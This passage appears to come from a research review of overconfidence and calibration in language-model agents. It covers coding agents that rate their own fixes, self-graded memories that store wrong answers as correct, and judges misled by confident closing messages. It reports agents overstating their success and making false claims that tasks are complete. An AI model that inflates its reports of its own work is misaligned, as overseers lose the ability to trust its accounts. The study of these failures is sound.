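If the threshold is 60%, staying put has a utility of 0 and winning has a utility of 1, then losing must have a utility of −1.5. A loss therefore counts one and a half times as much as an equal gain. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse at every level of profit, though most were less so once they had lost more than $2.

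A model with this threshold still accepts a contract if it estimates its chance at 80% when the true chance is 50%. Like the robot on the shortcut, it would look risk-seeking to someone who knew the true odds, but its threshold suggests it is risk-averse. Making it even more risk-averse would reduce bad bets, but it would also make the model decline good ones where its estimates were accurate.

The evidence for risk aversion is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. The model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have fitted the decision to the estimate. The instruction to decline uncertain contracts could also have raised its threshold for accepting one. A risk-neutral model that states 60% but acts on a belief of 50% will look risk-averse.

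Results from other experiments differ on how closely choices follow estimates. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Gemma 3 27B predicted when it would decline to answer. But when the researchers gave it a threshold to follow, a 1-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier test, RiskEval, in which models declined about equally often no matter how large the stated penalty for a wrong answer was. Applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterward would have produced better results.

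*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. In simple grid worlds, models often represented the relevant facts and values more reliably than they acted on them. Correcting such an agent's estimates would not be enough to fix its behavior.

### Coding agents that review their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer tasks. Agents built on three models tried to fix 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model then read each fix and estimated the chance that it was correct. The table compares the true success rates with the average estimates under three methods:

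| Model | True success rate | Ordinary review | Reviewer told to find bugs | Lower of two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 53% |

In a smaller test, GPT and Gemini rated their own and each other's fixes, and both overestimated in every case. GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own, so a preference for their own work does not explain these errors.

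Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success because it looked reasonable. The reviewer asked to look for bugs found that another part of the program would drop the new information, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

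A lower average estimate could mean that the reviewer detected more failures or merely that it gave lower estimates to all fixes. With GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates by 11 points for correct fixes and 12 for incorrect ones, so it added almost no information about which fixes were correct. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for incorrect fixes but only 5 for correct ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that the Gemini and Claude reviewers found real faults, although with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

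The last column of the table uses the lower of two estimates, one made before the work began and one after, much as TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Taking the lower estimate helped with GPT and Claude but had almost no effect with Gemini, whose estimates before the work averaged 99%. It also didn't help separate correct fixes from incorrect ones. Given one of each from GPT, the lower estimate ranked the correct fix first 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the higher estimate, though both figures are imprecise.

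### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Platt scaling can correct the estimates of a reviewer that is simply too optimistic. It fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes and uses it to convert each estimate into a probability. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the estimates and the success rates of fixes with similar estimates. Platt scaling reduced this error to 0.01 for GPT, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs.

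That figure probably overstates the benefit. A success rate measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so a calibration error of 0.01, or 1 point, suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. Estimating 35% for every fix would also give almost no calibration error, but it wouldn't help a user decide which fixes to accept. GPT's ordinary reviews ranked a correct fix above an incorrect one only 58% of the time, so most of the recalibrated estimates are probably close to 35%. A user who accepted only fixes with an estimated chance above 50% would then reject nearly all of them.

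Like shrinkage with equal noise, Platt scaling can change whether an agent acts, but it normally does not change which option the agent ranks first. It also requires known outcomes from similar tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports that recalibration reduced calibration error for all eight models it tested on physical tasks. Better information matters too. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that had dropped its mop without cleaning the stain was 99% sure that nothing had changed.

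Training can improve the estimates themselves. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small language model state its confidence c at each step of a task and rewarded it according to the final outcome Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The average reward is highest when c, the model's stated chance of success, equals the true chance. If the true chance is 30%, a model that states 90% gets 0.43 on average and one that states 30% gets 0.79. The full training reward also included terms for completing the task and for spreading out the estimates. In simulated household tasks, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The model mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail. It had more difficulty telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task, which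 an agent must do to choose among its own attempts.

Agents do not reliably get better at judging their chances as they work through a task. Barkan and colleagues asked models for new estimates after every step of a software repair, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, where a second agent watched the work, the estimates usually fell. But they fell by similar amounts for successful and unsuccessful attempts, so stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended many attempts that succeeded.

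### Newer models

Some later models still overrate their work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to recreate a program without its source code and then predict their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated consistently, and on several runs it predicted a score in the mid-90s when the real one was below 50.

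Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it predicted 86%. This need not mean that it judged its work better, because a model that always predicts about 85% will underestimate high scores and overestimate low ones. In one difficult case, Opus 5 and Sol both predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

Overconfidence also varies with the model and the task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before they started. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On the harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell.

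Agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, reported their own results far more accurately in *AutoformBench* (2026), where they translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Their final reports of success or failure matched an independent check in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and the other ten were all false claims of success. Lean can reject an invalid proof immediately, which probably explains much of the difference from tasks with hidden tests.

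### How a wrong answer becomes a trusted memory

An inflated estimate can outlast the task if the agent stores it. Many language-model agents learn by saving records of past tasks and reading them before similar new ones, without any change to the model itself. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied an agent of this kind that answers questions by writing database queries:

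1. It retrieves the four most similar past questions, along with its queries and the grades it gave them.
2. It makes a plan, using these records as examples, and writes a new query.
3. The same model grades the query without seeing the correct answer.
4. The agent stores the question, the query and the grade for later use.

If the model grades a wrong query as correct, the agent may copy the mistake from its memory. This agent graded 76% of its wrong queries as correct, compared with 90% of its right ones. In a separate test on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%.

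Inflated grades can matter even if the agent ignores them when choosing which records to retrieve, because it still sees the grades and can put more trust in a wrong query marked correct. The agent failed 32% of the time when none of the four retrieved records was a wrong query marked correct, and 61% of the time when all four were.

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop. If the agent starts with clean memories and fails 32% of the time, its lenient grading makes 28% of its trusted memories wrong. They estimate that these wrong memories raise its failure rate to 43%, which raises the share of new trusted memories that are wrong to 39%. In their estimate, this share settles at 45%, close to the 42% they observed.

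The link between bad memories and failure is weaker evidence that the memories cause failures than it looks. Without any memory, the agent failed 47.6% of the time, so the 32% failure rate with clean memories is probably partly due to easier questions. The agent with memory failed 46% of the time overall. At that rate, its lenient grading alone would make 42% of the trusted memories wrong, whatever caused the failures. The researchers found the same link within three levels of difficulty, but even within one level, similar questions can be hard for the same reason.

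### Why a second judge may repeat the error

One possible correction is to ask another model to check the grades. If the correction moves each stored grade a fraction α of the way toward the checker's grade, then

new error = (1 − α) × old error + α × checker's error

Suppose a wrong answer deserves a grade of 0 and the agent gave it 1. A checker that makes the same mistake also gives it 1, so the grade stays at 1 for any α. A checker that gives it 0 lowers the grade to 0.5 when α is 0.5. Averaging grades from several checkers helps little if they all make the same mistake.

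Asadolahi and colleagues tested this on 300 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. Its original grades correlated with the truth at 0.22. Corrections based on GPT-5.4's judgments raised the correlation to 0.32, while averaging the judgments of three GPT models raised it only to 0.27. When all three models agreed, they were right 21% of the time. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised the correlation to 0.81. The difference may come partly from missing knowledge, since a model that doesn't know a fact cannot reliably judge an answer about it.

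Judges can also be misled by the same signs as the agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language-model judges often took an agent's confident closing message as proof of success. On tasks in simulated personal apps, where agents marked tasks complete without writing such a message, the best judge ranked a real success above a false one only 54% of the time. Judges there tended to mistake long, complex sequences of actions for success.

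### LUCID

Asadolahi and colleagues' method, LUCID, looks for signs of failure that don't depend on a model's opinion. It changes a stored grade from correct to wrong in any of these cases:

- The query produces an error, runs too long or gives different results when repeated.
- It returns an empty result for a question that should have an answer.
- It searches for a specific name or value that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another record.

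With LUCID, the agent still retrieves the record but no longer treats it as a good example. LUCID doesn't rewrite the query or call a language model.

The researchers tested LUCID on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark for database queries. The agent answered 56.9% correctly with LUCID, 54.0% with its original grades, and 52.4% without memory. The first two figures are averages over two random orders of the questions, in which LUCID improved on the original grades by 1.9 and 3.9 points. Even the inflated memories helped on average, and correcting them raised the benefit of memory from 1.6 points to 4.5.

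About 90% of the records that LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all records. This precision matters because lowering the grade of a good record can do harm. If correcting a bad record helps by g on average and downgrading a good one hurts by h, the method helps when its precision exceeds h/(g + h). If g and h are equal, this threshold is 50%.

LUCID misses many errors, though. A wrong query keeps its good grade if it runs without failing and returns plausible results. In the comparison, LUCID also gets information about execution failures that the original grader may not have used well. An agent that used those failures only to repair its queries might have improved too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of less inflated memories.

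Errors can also persist without grades. Some agents write general lessons from past tasks, and *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that these lessons can accumulate errors, especially if the agent keeps a lesson because it helped with the task it came from. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can derive the same mistaken rule again from the stored record of its actions.

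### When bad luck becomes a lesson

Memory can also make a good option look worse than it is. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested what language models learn from a single random outcome. In each of 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, the agent could use either of two tools. One had succeeded in 80% to 93% of several hundred past runs and the other in 50% to 70%.

The model first read an account of a run in which an agent used one of two tools and either succeeded or had a temporary failure. It then wrote a lesson from the run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model saw the full record of both tools, the latest result and one stored memory, and chose a tool for the next run.

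One more failure should barely change which tool an agent chooses. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still well above the worse tool's 60.4%.

Yet after the better tool failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from that failure in memory. With an irrelevant memory instead, they switched in only 0.4% of cases, although they saw the same record and knew about the same failure. In the sample task, switching 11.6% of the time would lower the average chance of success on the next run by about 2.8 percentage points.

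A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect. The models chose that tool in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant memory. This is consistent with the harm from inflated grades, because the models here knew the true outcomes and had a long record that contradicted the lucky result. An agent that grades itself without such a record has less reason to doubt an apparent success.

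The overreaction to failure resembles the hot stove effect, but here it moved the agents toward the less reliable option. An agent that underestimates a safe action can therefore take more risk, even if it doesn't overestimate the alternative.

The lesson's effect appeared to depend on the wording of the record. The lesson increased switching by about 4 points in tasks where the record stated that failures were independent, compared with 18 points where it did not. Without that statement, a model might reasonably suspect that the tool had developed a fault, but the lesson gave it no new evidence of one.

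The switching rate also varied widely among the 11 models. Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson Opus 5.5 wrote correctly described the failure as "expected variance". Because each model wrote the lessons it later read, the experiment can't show whether the weaker results came from writing bad lessons or from misreading them.

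ReasoningBank's instructions may contribute to the problem. After a failure, the model has to explain what went wrong and suggest ways to prevent it, which implies that the decision was at fault. When Nakayashiki added an instruction to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the switching rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, which switched in 15% to 18% of cases under all three versions. All the failures in the experiment were due to chance, so it is unknown whether the revised instructions would also keep an agent from learning that a tool had really stopped working.
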